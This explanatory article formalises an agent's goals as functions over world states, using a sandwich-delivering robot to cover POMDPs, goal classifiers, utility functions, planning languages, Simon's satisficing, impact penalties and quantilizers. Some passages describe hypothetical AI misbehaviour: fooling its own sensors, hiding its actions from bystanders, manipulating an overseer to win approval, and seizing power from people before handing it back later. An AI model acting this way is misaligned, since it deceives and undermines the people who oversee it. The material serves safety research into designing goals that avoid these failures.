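# Formalising an agent's goals as functions over world states

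## States, observations and goals: the basic definitions

Researchers often write an artificial agent's goal as a function that takes a description of the world and returns either a verdict, favourable or unfavourable, or a number that measures how favourable that world is. Automated planning has mostly used verdicts, and decision theory has mostly used numbers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a number at every time step. Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to describe agents in general mathematical terms, draws on all three fields. Much of this research concerns environmental goals, which are about how things are in the world rather than what the agent's sensors show.

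For example, a robot must put a sandwich in a room that it sees only through a camera. The example is adapted from Taylor and colleagues (2016), who also gave their system a scale and a person with a button to press whenever there is food in the room. They used it to show that fooling the sensors is different from providing food. Three conditions of the room are enough here: a real sandwich is on the table, a printed picture of a sandwich is in front of the camera and there is no sandwich, or the room contains neither.

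### The robot's world as a formal model

A world state is a description of how the world is at one moment, complete enough to fix the probabilities of what follows each action. In Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, this requirement amounts to the Markov property, which means that given the present state and the action, knowing the earlier states would not change the probabilities of the next one. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) adds that the state must determine whether the goal holds. A state can omit anything that affects neither those probabilities nor whether the goal holds. For example, the states of the textbook's delivery robot record where the robot and the parcels are but omit the colour of the floor.

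An action is something the agent can do in one time step, and an observation is what its sensors detect at one moment. Different world states can produce the same observation, as the real sandwich and the good printed picture do. A model with all these parts is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Cifuentes (2026) defines it without a reward, as the tuple (S, A, P, O, Ω), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

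| Part | Meaning | In the sandwich case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of world states | Sandwich, picture, empty |
| A | The set of actions | Wait, put an object down, move the camera |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | How often the robot drops the sandwich on the way |
| O | The set of observations | Camera images with and without a sandwich in them |
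| Ω | The probability of each observation, given the state | How often an empty room yields an image that seems to contain a sandwich |

Notation and definitions vary between authors. Kaelbling and colleagues use Ω for the set of observations and O for the observation function. They also let the observation depend on the last action as well as the resulting state, and include a reward function R in the definition. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) describes a "goal POMDP", which has a goal state instead of R. Leaving out the reward is useful because the five parts then describe only how the world works, and one can attach different goals to the same world. Cifuentes's agents, for example, take the goal as a separate input.

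A history is a sequence of states and actions, s₀a₀s₁a₁…. An observation history, o₀a₀o₁a₁…, has observations in place of states. The robot has access only to observation histories, so its policy is a function π from finite observation histories to probability distributions over actions. π gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the camera has shown and the robot has done so far.

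It matters that a policy can use the whole sequence of observations, not just the latest image. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, two of which look identical. To reach the third state, the agent must take one action in the first and a different action in the second. A deterministic policy that reads only the current observation repeats the same action and never arrives, whereas a policy that chooses at random arrives with probability one. He also notes that an agent can achieve its goal without knowing it, because goals are defined over states while policies read observations. If the camera fails just as the robot puts the sandwich down, the goal is achieved but no observation shows this.

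What the robot can keep is a belief, a probability distribution b over world states. Kaelbling and colleagues prove nothing exotic here; they apply the ordinary rules of probability. After action a and observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is the predicted probability of s′ after the action. It is multiplied by Ω(o | s′), the probability of the observation in s′, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot begins with probability 0.45 for the sandwich, 0.05 for the picture and 0.50 for the empty room. It waits, which changes nothing in the room, and its camera records an image with a sandwich in it. Such an image has probability 0.9 in the first two states and 0.1 in the third, where a shadow might cause it. The products are 0.405, 0.045 and 0.05, which sum to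 0.5, so the new belief is 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10. The empty room is now much less likely, but the real sandwich is still nine times as probable as the picture because the image was equally probable in both states.

An agent can use actions to distinguish states that look alike. Kaelbling and colleagues place an agent in a row of four squares, with the goal in the third, and the other three squares look the same. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent begins with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east twice without seeing the goal, and ends with probability 0.736 of being in the easternmost square. The moves help the agent locate itself because their results depend on which square it is in. The robot could similarly move the camera, since a sheet of paper and a sandwich look different from the side.

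### From goal sets to utility functions

A goal classifier is a function g: S → {0, 1} that returns 1 for favourable states and 0 for the rest. The states it accepts form the goal set, G = {s ∈ S : g(s) = 1}, so g and G determine each other. For the robot, g returns 1 for the state with the sandwich and 0 for the state with the picture and for the empty room. Because g takes the state of the room as input, it differs from a function that classifies camera images, which might well accept the picture.

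Goal sets are often large because most goals leave most features of a state unspecified. In one of Poole and Mackworth's examples, an agent in a video game has to collect four coins and finish at position (1, 1). A state records the agent's position, its fuel and which coins it has, and the goal set contains every state with that position and all four coins, whatever the fuel level. Planning languages define goals using conditions of this kind.

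A utility function U: S → ℝ gives each state a number. The obvious alternative is a bare ranking of states from best to worst, and *Values*, a wiki entry on agent foundations, explains why a ranking falls short. If going left changes nothing and going right leads to either a good or a bad outcome, the order of the three outcomes does not settle whether the risk is worth taking. Numbers settle it by way of expected utility. Under a belief b this is

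EU(b) = Σₛ b(s) · U(s),

the average of the utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state. To evaluate an action, one first works out the belief that the action would lead to:

EU(a) = Σₛ′ Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′).

We can assign utility 10 to the real sandwich, 2 to the empty room and 0 to the picture. The empty room scores higher than the picture because a person who finds the room empty will look for lunch elsewhere. Under the belief computed above, leaving the room as it is has expected utility 0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.10 × 2 = 8.3.

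A goal classifier is a utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1. When U = g, every term outside the goal set G is zero, so the expected utility is Σ b(s) over the states in G. This is the probability that the goal holds, here 0.81. An agent that maximises the expected value of g therefore maximises its probability of success. A utility function can also be converted into a goal classifier by choosing a threshold and accepting every state above it, but this loses information. In the example, g assigns 0 to both the picture and the empty room, while U assigns them different values.

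The sizes of the gaps between utilities carry meaning, as a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Rain has probability 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry without one has 10, so taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. Change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8 and their order stays the same, yet taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it 4.4. The advice has reversed. What one may safely do to a utility function is multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant, and for this reason a goal classifier with values 3 and 7 leads to the same choices as one with 0 and 1. (The encyclopedia uses "state" for things outside the agent's control, such as the rain. The states that U evaluates here are closer to what it calls outcomes.)

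Reward is different from utility. A reward is a number that a reinforcement learning agent receives at each time step, and training pushes the agent to make the sum of these numbers over time large, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues define the reward function R(s, a) on the true state and the action, so mathematically it is a function of the world, as U is. Taylor and colleagues use "utility function" when the objective refers to elements of the agent's own world model (its representation of the possible states and of how actions change them), and "reward" when the number is part of what the agent perceives. By these definitions, the person's button press is a reward and the 10 attached to the sandwich state is a utility, and the two agree only as long as the button presses match the state of the room.

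As defined so far, both g and U depend only on a single moment. A utility function can also take a whole history as its input, so its value can depend on how a state came about.

### Two senses of "situation"

The situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions and change, uses the term "situation" for what a goal evaluates, and the term has had two meanings. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) define a situation in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. They add that the universe is too large to describe completely, so a program can only hold some facts about a situation. These facts are expressed using fluents, which are functions that take a situation as input. A propositional fluent returns true or false. For example, in(Sandwich, Room, s) is true when the sandwich is in the room in situation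 s, which is exactly the form of a goal classifier. Another function, result(p, σ, s), returns the situation that results when p carries out the action or strategy σ in s. Planning then means finding a σ that results in a situation where the goal fluent is true.

Ray Reiter, whose version is the usual one today, used "situation" differently, to mean a finite sequence of actions, without the states in between. "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history," he wrote in *The Situation Calculus Ontology* (1997). For example, do(put_down, do(enter, init)) is the sequence in which the robot enters the room and puts the sandwich down, where init is the situation before any action. Poole and Mackworth point out two differences between these situations and states. Several situations can lead to the same state, as when the robot could have come in by either of two doors, and a state that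 no sequence of actions can reach has no situation. Defining situations this way helps with planning, because a program that searches for a situation in which the goal is true gets the plan as its answer.

The formula in(Sandwich, Room, s) tests different things depending on whether s is a snapshot or a sequence of actions. A function of snapshots must give the same result for a given snapshot, however the robot got there. A function of action sequences can also depend on the route, so it could reject a delivery in which the robot emptied someone else's lunch box. However, we can work out where the sandwich is from a sequence of actions only if further axioms supply the initial facts and the effects of every action. Poole and Mackworth's presentation assumes deterministic actions in a fully observable world. If the robot drops the sandwich one time in ten, the same sequence can end in success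 or failure.

### World states as states of a model

All of these definitions begin with a set S that somebody has to supply. McCarthy and Hayes used a gas to illustrate why this is difficult. In theory, the state of a gas is the position, velocity and excitation of every particle, but nobody measures these for even one molecule, and practical knowledge of a gas consists of quantities like pressure and temperature. They called the first kind of description metaphysically adequate and the second epistemologically adequate. Any goal function that an agent can compute takes the second kind as its input, so in practice a "world state" is a state of some model.

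How much a model contains depends on its purpose. *General agents contain world models* (2025) counts any approximation of the transition function P as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a world model must represent the hidden state, how observations arise from it and how actions change it, but need not be an exhaustive copy of the world.

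*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of such a state written out for an agent built on a language model. One component lists the task goal, the agent's location, the objects it holds, the objects it has seen, and whether each container is open, marked as true, false or unknown. A real container is always either open or not, so "unknown" describes the agent's information. The list therefore mixes state with belief, which may be sensible engineering but does not match the meaning of S above.

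Simulated environments avoid part of this problem because a program can access their true state, which it can't do for a real room seen through a camera. *World State Generator* (2026) gives each of its artificial worlds a goal in two forms: a sentence for the agent to read and a check that a program runs on the world's entities. The check is a goal classifier, and it can use the true state because those entities make up the whole world.

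One can express the gap with a function φ that maps each condition w of the real world to the model state φ(w) that represents it. The agent's utility for w is then U(φ(w)). If φ maps the real sandwich and the printed picture to the same model state, no choice of U can make the agent prefer the sandwich, because U receives the same input in both cases. Adding detail to the model helps only if it distinguishes the conditions that matter.

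*Values* lists further difficulties with the same origin. When the model is wrong, it is unclear what utility the actual world has. When the agent learns and its model changes, the old utility function may have no sensible counterpart on the new states. Two agents in the same world will also usually have different models. This matters here because the goal comes from a person, and the condition that person would describe as a sandwich in the room may not correspond to any state or set of states in the robot's model.

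## Goals as yes-or-no tests on states

In principle, one could write a goal classifier as a table with a row for every state, but the table soon becomes too large. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, considers a world with only 300 two-valued features. It has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, a trillion times the number of elementary particles he assumes are in the universe. Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal, therefore describe the goal set by a condition.

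### Conditions in place of lists

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe a planner for a robot that pushes boxes and finds its way around. The program stores a state as a set of logical formulas, and the goal is one more formula. The task "push a box to place b" becomes

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which means that some object u is a box and is at b. Any box will do, and the formula leaves open where the robot and the other boxes end up. To find out whether a state satisfies the goal, the program looks for a proof of the goal from the formulas that describe the state. It gives up after a fixed amount of effort, so a goal that is true but hard to prove can fail the test.

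A simpler version of the STRIPS language needs no proofs. A state s is the set of basic facts that are true in it, and every fact outside the set is false. The goal consists of a set N of facts that must be true and a set M of facts that must be false:

g(s) = 1 if N ⊆ s and M ∩ s = ∅, and g(s) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the sandwich robot has one hand and works in two places, the kitchen and the room. A sandwich and an apple start in the kitchen. The goal is N = {At(sandwich, room)}, with M empty. The robot can be in either place, and each object can be in either place or in the hand, though not both objects in the hand at once. This gives 16 states, of which six satisfy the goal, because the apple has three possible positions and the robot has two. With ten more objects, there are 57,344 states and 26,624 of them satisfy the goal, but the goal still contains only one fact.

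Three actions are enough for this world:

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp(x, p) | At(robot, p), At(x, p), HandEmpty | Holding(x) | At(x, p), HandEmpty |
| Move(p, q) | At(robot, p) | At(robot, q) | At(robot, p) |
| PutDown(x, p) | At(robot, p), Holding(x) | At(x, p), HandEmpty | Holding(x) |

Any fact that an action does not list stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because an earlier system needed a separate axiom for each kind of fact that an action does not change, such as the position of the apple when the robot moves.

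The condition also guides the search. Only PutDown(sandwich, room) makes At(sandwich, room) true, and it requires the robot to be in the room with the sandwich in its hand. To hold the sandwich, the robot must pick it up, which it can do at the start. Working backwards gives the plan PickUp(sandwich, kitchen), Move(kitchen, room), PutDown(sandwich, room), without considering the apple. If the planner could only run g on finished states, without access to the facts in N, it would have to propose whole plans and test each one. Pollock thinks agents have goals to guide this search. The value of a plan depends on all its effects, but there are far too many plans to evaluate, and a plan that aims at something valuable is at least likely to be worth evaluating.

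*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) set out a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that different planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL description lists the actions in one part and the objects, starting state and goal in another, so the same actions can be used with many different goals. The robot's goal is written (:goal (at sandwich room)). Later versions added numerical quantities and conditions on the course of a plan, but according to Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers with a planning algorithm and a clear definition of success. In 55 of them, a plan's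 success depended only on whether the goal condition held at the end.

A condition on states does not settle when it has to hold. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes three cases, which we can write for a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

| Kind of goal | Where the condition must hold | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
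| Achievement | In the final state | g(s_T) = 1 |
| Maintenance | In every state along the way | g(s_t) = 1 for all t |
| Transient | In at least one state along the way | g(s_t) = 1 for some t |

The same g can serve as an achievement, maintenance or transient goal. Suppose g tests whether the kitchen door is closed, and the door is closed at the start. As an achievement goal, g allows the robot to open the door if it closes it again afterwards. As a maintenance goal, g requires the door to stay closed, which keeps the robot in the kitchen permanently. As a transient goal, g is already satisfied at the start. Maintenance goals often express safety requirements, such as keeping away from bad states. Maintenance and transient goals both depend on a sequence of states rather than a single state, and temporal logic offers a general notation for such conditions. The textbook also lists resource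 goals, such as using as little fuel as possible, but these compare plans by how much of a resource they use and are not yes-or-no tests.

### Goals and preferences

A planner treats all the states in the goal set alike, but a person who asks for a sandwich probably also cares how soon it comes and what condition the kitchen is left in. So if p is a goal, what can we infer about the person's preferences?

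Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, reject the simplest account of a goal p, that every outcome with p is better than every outcome without it. Their counterexample is the hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how many there are, how good they are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

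Their own answer is that outcomes with p are at least as good as outcomes without it, *other things equal*. To make this precise, describe each outcome by whether p holds and by r, which stands for all its other features. Then p is a goal if

U(p, r) ≥ U(¬p, r) for every r for which both outcomes are possible,

and it is a strict goal if the inequality is strict for at least one r. (Wellman and Doyle use only the order of preference, so any utility function with the same order gives the same result.) A monkey with bananas and a broken leg differs from a healthy monkey without bananas in two respects, so the definition does not compare them. It also covers only the desirability of p. When people adopt a goal they usually commit themselves to pursuing it too, and Wellman and Doyle leave that part aside.

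The definition relies on changing p while everything else stays the same, and whether this is possible depends on how we describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle show this with p as "I am wearing a raincoat". A coat is better than no coat in the rain, and worse in dry weather. The utilities below are made up to fit that description:

| Outcome | Utility | "Coat and no rain" | "No coat and no rain" |
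|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, rain | 5 | False | False |
| No coat, rain | 0 | False | False |
| Coat, no rain | 8 | True | False |
| No coat, no rain | 10 | False | True |

If the features are simply "coat" and "rain", neither wearing a coat nor going without one is a goal, because a coat raises utility in rain and lowers it in dry weather. If we instead describe each outcome by "coat" and the two features in the last columns, we can compare coat with no coat, other things equal, only where two rows agree in both of those columns. Only the rainy rows do, and the coat is better in the rain, so wearing a coat becomes a goal, although no preference has changed. If we replace those two features with "coat and rain" and "no coat and rain", only the dry rows are comparable, and going without a coat becomes the goal.

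Wellman and Doyle prove that this problem arises for any p that is sometimes better and sometimes worse than its opposite. Some descriptions make p a goal, and others make its opposite a goal. However, if p is a goal under a description in which every combination of features is possible, it is a goal under all descriptions. The features in an agent's model of the world therefore affect which statements count as its goals. One remedy is to add the qualification to the goal, which becomes "it is not raining or I have a coat on". Another is to find the more basic goal behind it, here "I am dry". A third is to state the goal only for rainy outcomes.

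Planners often split the goal "A and B" into the separate goals A and B. This is not always valid, because the combination can be a goal even when A and B are not goals on their own. A truck that is loaded and fuelled by seven o'clock is useful, but a loaded truck without fuel might be worse than an empty one, because it blocks the loading bay.

Achieving a real goal also doesn't always make things better, because the actions that bring about p usually change r as well. Pollock gives the example of someone who would like a dish of vanilla ice cream, and whose friend offers to provide it if they eat a dill pickle first. Accepting the offer would achieve the goal, but it is not a good plan, because ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle.

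### Simon's satisfactory payoff

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) used a threshold on a numerical scale to describe how people with limited knowledge and computing power might choose. His payoff V(s) is 1 if the outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. The person looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes the first one found. This saves a great deal of computation. When Simon tried it on two chess positions where looking sixteen moves ahead meant considering about 10²⁴ legal variations, he had to examine fewer than 100.

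One objection to a yes-or-no test is that any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replies that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller then has to decide where to set the threshold. Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals the average price the seller can expect after rejecting that day's offers and continuing in the best way.

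For example, suppose one offer comes on each of three days, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $25,000, and the seller must sell by the third. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which brings $18,333 on average, so the threshold on the second day is $18,333. On the first day it is (25,000 + 18,333 + 18,333)/3, or about $20,556. An offer of $16,000 is therefore unsatisfactory on the first two days but satisfactory on the third. A seller who follows these thresholds can expect $22,037 on average, while one who accepts anything above $15,000 on the first two days can expect $20,259.

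The goal set thus depends on the utilities of the prices, the probabilities of future offers and the time left. Simon notes that real sellers do not know those probabilities, so they start with a high price and adjust it according to the offers they get. More generally, he suggests that people raise their standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. A goal set written down once, as in STRIPS, does not adjust in this way.

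### Partial success, deadlines and cost

A goal classifier gives all failures the same value. Haddawy and Hanks mention a request for a robot to bring three books from the library, or the other two if one is out on loan. The robot could bring any of eight sets of books, including the empty set, which makes 28 pairs to compare. A classifier for "all three books" separates the full set from the other seven and treats the remaining 21 pairs as ties, so if one book is out, it gives the robot no reason to bring the other two.

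We could instead treat each book as a separate goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense. A set of books is then at least as good as any smaller set it contains, other things equal, which ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of sets. The ranking of the other nine, such as the first book alone against the second and third together, depends on how much each book matters, and the three goals do not include that information.

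The previous section showed that an agent with a two-valued utility function maximises its probability of success. In earlier work, Haddawy and Hanks proved the converse, that a higher probability of reaching the goal always means a higher expected utility only if the utility function is two-valued. If utility also depends on how late the books arrive or how much fuel the robot uses, the two criteria will rank some plans differently.

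Their method keeps the goals but gives each one a utility function of its own. It evaluates a chronicle c, a record of the state of the world at every time, and in its simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + k_R U_R(c).

Here Uᵢ measures how well c satisfies goal i, U_R covers resources such as fuel, money and wear, and the weights set the rates at which these trade off against each other. The sum is valid only if the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on how far the others are satisfied. (A somewhat weaker assumption gives a formula that also contains products of the Uᵢ.) The example of the loaded and fuelled truck violates this condition, so Haddawy and Hanks would treat loading and fuelling as parts of a single goal.

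For each goal they separate what the agent should achieve from when it should achieve it. Partial success gets an intermediate value. If the goal is to have block B on top of a red block, they give 1.0 to B on a red block, 0.7 to B on a block of another colour and 0 to B on nothing. Lateness enters through weights for the different times. Their longest example is a delivery of four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse, where deliveries have value for forty minutes and are worth less each minute. From the answers of an imaginary decision maker they work out that a ton delivered in minute i adds 20/41 to the utility in the first minute and steadily less afterwards, which comes to (41 − i)/82. They then compare two plans:

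- Plan 1 has a 50% chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes, with utility 79/82, and a 50% chance of delivering two tons in the first minute, with utility 80/82. Its expected utility is 79.5/82, or about 0.970.
- Plan 2 has a 60% chance of delivering two tons in the second minute, with utility 78/82, and a 40% chance of delivering two tons in the first. Its expected utility is 78.8/82, or about 0.961.

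Plan 1 is slightly better because its tomatoes tend to arrive earlier. Neither plan can deliver four tons, so a goal classifier for the full delivery would assign both 0.

Because the total is a sum of separate parts, a planner can still search efficiently. It can calculate the most that an unfinished plan could score on each goal, and drop the plan if another is certain to do better. But somebody has to provide the numbers by answering questions about gambles, such as which probability of a full delivery would be as good as a guaranteed partial delivery. Wellman and Doyle had already objected to planners that add a constant amount of utility for each goal, arguing that this assumes much more about preferences than people usually mean when they state a goal.

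### When to stop

Taylor and colleagues, who introduced the sandwich example, also discuss an AI system instructed to make just 1,000 paperclips. They worry that it might use every resource it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors are working. Although the system gains nothing from a 1,001st paperclip, it does gain from being more certain that it has made the first 1,000.

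Give success utility 1 and failure utility 0, and suppose that the system has finished and believes with probability 0.99 that it has made 1,000. It can stop, or it can count again and replace any that are missing, which would raise the probability to 0.999. The gain in expected utility is

0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009.

This gain is small, but stopping gains nothing, so a system that maximises expected utility counts again. If each further check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure, the next one adds 0.0009 and the one after that adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so another check is always better than stopping.

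Utility must therefore include a penalty for effort. If each check subtracts 0.001, the first check is worthwhile because it adds 0.009, but the second is not because it adds only 0.0009. If the penalty is 0.00001, the system makes three checks. The utility after n checks is g minus n times the penalty, which is no longer a two-valued function. The result also depends on what the penalty covers. A system penalised for using electricity but not for using other people's time might ask a thousand people to count the paperclips.

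Simon's chooser would stop as soon as it found an action whose possible outcomes were all satisfactory. In the paperclip case no such action exists, because every plan has some chance of failing. The 1953 draft of Simon's paper also contains a rule for uncertain outcomes, which accepts any action whose expected payoff is at least some constant k. With payoffs of 0 and 1, it accepts any plan whose probability of success is at least k.

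### Features that the goal omits

The condition At(sandwich, room) leaves out nearly everything else about the state. In Wellman and Doyle's account, a goal applies "other things equal", meaning that whatever it leaves out is held fixed. A planner that maximises the probability of g ignores this qualification. It acts as if g were worth achieving whatever else changes, which is the interpretation the hungry monkey example was meant to rule out.

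In a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is bad if we care about one of those variables.

If a variable has no effect on the goal, the system has no reason to change it or protect it. The system pushes a variable to an extreme when doing so makes the goal even slightly more likely. Suppose the robot's probability of delivering the sandwich by noon is 1 − 0.01/v, where v is its speed in metres per second. The probability is 0.99 at a walking pace of 1 metre per second and 0.999 at 10 metres per second. Because it keeps rising with v, the robot goes as fast as its motor allows. If there is a vase in the corridor, the robot will accept any risk to it for an extra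 0.009 of probability, because g has the same value whether or not the vase is broken.

Haddawy and Hanks's resource term would help if its designers had thought of the vase. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family with materials taken from the neighbours' houses. We could penalise that too, but we cannot list every such effect in advance. Taylor and colleagues discuss two more general replies, as these stood in 2016.

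### Impact penalties

The idea of an impact penalty is to reduce the system's score for large changes to the world, whatever they are. In a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that Taylor and colleagues describe, the designers choose a null policy ∅, for example one in which the robot stays switched off, and a set of features V that summarises the world. The system predicts the probability distribution of V under its own policy π and under ∅. The impact of π is the distance D between the two distributions. A robot with a yes-or-no goal could then maximise

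Pr(goal | π) − λ · D(V_π, V_∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A suitable D is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Let V record only whether the vase is broken, and suppose that the robot breaks it half the time at 10 metres per second and never at 1 metre per second. The distance is 0.5 for the fast policy and 0 for the slow one. With λ = 0.1, the fast policy scores 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949 and the slow one scores 0.99, so the robot chooses the slow policy. The penalty outweighs the fast policy's extra 0.009 whenever λ is greater than 0.018.

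The calculation works because V includes the vase. If people choose the features by hand, they can forget some, just as they can when they write the goal. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the features might come from the system's own world model, but a detailed V creates what they regard as the main difficulty: the penalty applies to all changes, including the ones we want. A family that lives in a house for years will work differently and affect the local economy because of it, so the system can score better by building the house and then keeping the family out. A system might also put great effort into keeping bystanders from noticing what it does, since their reactions would count as impact.

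Taylor and colleagues propose separating wanted from unwanted effects by their causes. The system would be penalised for every effect except those that follow from achieving the goal, such as the family moving into the house. This rule does not exactly match what people want. If the house later collapsed because of a bad design, the system would not be penalised, because the collapse follows from building the house. It would be penalised for spending money on materials, which is acceptable but does not follow from the finished house. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system also ask its operator about the effects it expects.

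### Mild optimisation

The second reply is to limit how hard the system optimises. Game developers already do something similar when they restrict how far ahead a computer opponent can search, so that people have a chance of winning. Many AI systems in 2016 were mild optimisers only because they weren't capable of more, and Taylor and colleagues point out that this becomes less reliable as systems improve.

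The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested applying Simon's idea by letting the system accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9% probability of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. This removes the need for endless checks. However, as Bostrom acknowledges, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan may well pass the test. The threshold is another yes-or-no test, applied to plans instead of states, and all plans that pass count as equally good. Simon's house seller was in a safer position because the buyers decided which offers came and in what order. A planning system generates its own options, so its behaviour depends on which ones it generates first.

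Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, makes this order explicit. It starts with a probability distribution over actions, the base distribution, and picks at random from the best 1% of it, ranked by probability of success. Restricting the choice to 1% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. If a disastrous plan has probability one in a million under the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most one in ten thousand. A system that maximises the probability of success would choose that plan every time if it ranked highest. The same reasoning limits harm that nobody has thought of. If the actions in the base distribution cause little harm on average, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that average.

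A random action from the base distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its best 1% has to have a good chance of completing the task. Taylor and colleagues consider it difficult to define a distribution that meets both requirements. For delivering a sandwich, one might use records of people carrying food to a room, since most of those deliveries are harmless and successful. No such records exist for a task nobody has ever completed, such as curing a disease that has no cure, and few of even the best 1% of actions people would ordinarily take are likely to succeed.

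## Goals over histories, observations and actions

Most of the goal functions so far take a single world state as input, but other inputs are possible. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger start from a POMDP and add a set of internal states, such as the agent's memories. The environment produces an observation, the observation changes the internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can assign numbers to environment states, observations, internal states or actions.

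| Input | Xu and Hubinger's example | A version for the sandwich robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | An agent that values the number of paperclips in the universe | There is a sandwich in the room |
| Observations | A video game player that values the sight of a high score | The camera image contains a sandwich |
| Internal states | A "meditation bot" that cares only about inner peace | The robot's memory contains the entry "sandwich delivered" |
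| Actions | A "twitch bot" that only wants to twitch | The robot makes the put-down movement |

An ordinary delivery satisfies all four goals. A printed picture in front of the camera satisfies only the goal about observations, and so would a delusion box, which replaces the true camera images with ones the robot chooses. A false memory satisfies the goal about internal states, and lowering an empty hand satisfies the goal about actions.

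An agent's observations do not determine what its goal is about. Xu and Hubinger's paperclip agent sees only a computer monitor, but its utility function counts paperclips in the universe. An agent's behaviour may not reveal what its goal is about either. If every state of a test room produces a different camera image, a robot that wants sandwiches and a robot that wants images of sandwiches will act the same way. Xu and Hubinger note that many toy agents are ambiguous in this respect.

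A goal can also combine several inputs. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible but will never lie assigns value to both environment states and actions. A weak-willed person pursues outcomes in some moods and follows habits in others, so their internal state determines which kind of goal applies.

Xu and Hubinger also consider utility functions that take the agent's whole decision rule as input. Their example is an agent that seeks a human overseer's approval. If the agent chooses each action for the approval that will follow, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer. If it instead adopts the decision rule that the overseer would approve of most, it has no direct reason to do so, because an openly manipulative rule would get little approval. However, the agent might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

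### Two histories with the same final state

Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only sandwich, and neither sees how the robot decides between them. In one history, the robot tosses a coin, Ann wins, and the robot returns the coin to its drawer before giving her the sandwich. In the other, it gives her the sandwich without a toss because it always serves Ann first. Both histories end with the coin in the drawer and the sandwich in Ann's hand, so someone who cares about fairness needs a utility function over histories to distinguish the two.

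One could add an entry to the state that records whether the robot tossed the coin before the delivery. Poole and Mackworth's definition requires this, since a state must determine whether the goal holds. But the new entry records a fact about the past, which nobody can verify by inspecting the room. If the goal refers instead to a present trace, such as a line in a log file, the robot can write the line without tossing the coin.

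In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes compares the goals "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI system could achieve the second by taking power from people now and returning it much later. The final state might be the same as if they had never lost control, so no ranking of final states can express the first goal.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic expresses goals of this kind as formulas that are true or false of a whole history. Richens and colleagues use a small part of it in *General agents contain world models*. Their basic goal consists of a set g of state-action pairs and one of three time operators:

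- Now requires the present pair to be in g.
- Next, written ○, requires the pair one step later to be in g.
- Eventually, written ◇, requires the agent to reach g at some time.

Because g contains pairs, a goal can demand an action as well as a condition of the world. Basic goals combine into a sequence ⟨φ₁, …, φₙ⟩, which the agent must satisfy in that order, and n is the depth of the sequence. Sequences combine by "or", written ∨, and the depth of the result is that of its longest sequence. The fair procedure for the sandwich has depth 3:

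⟨◇[toss], ○[heads], ◇[give to Ann]⟩ ∨ ⟨◇[toss], ○[tails], ◇[give to Ben]⟩.

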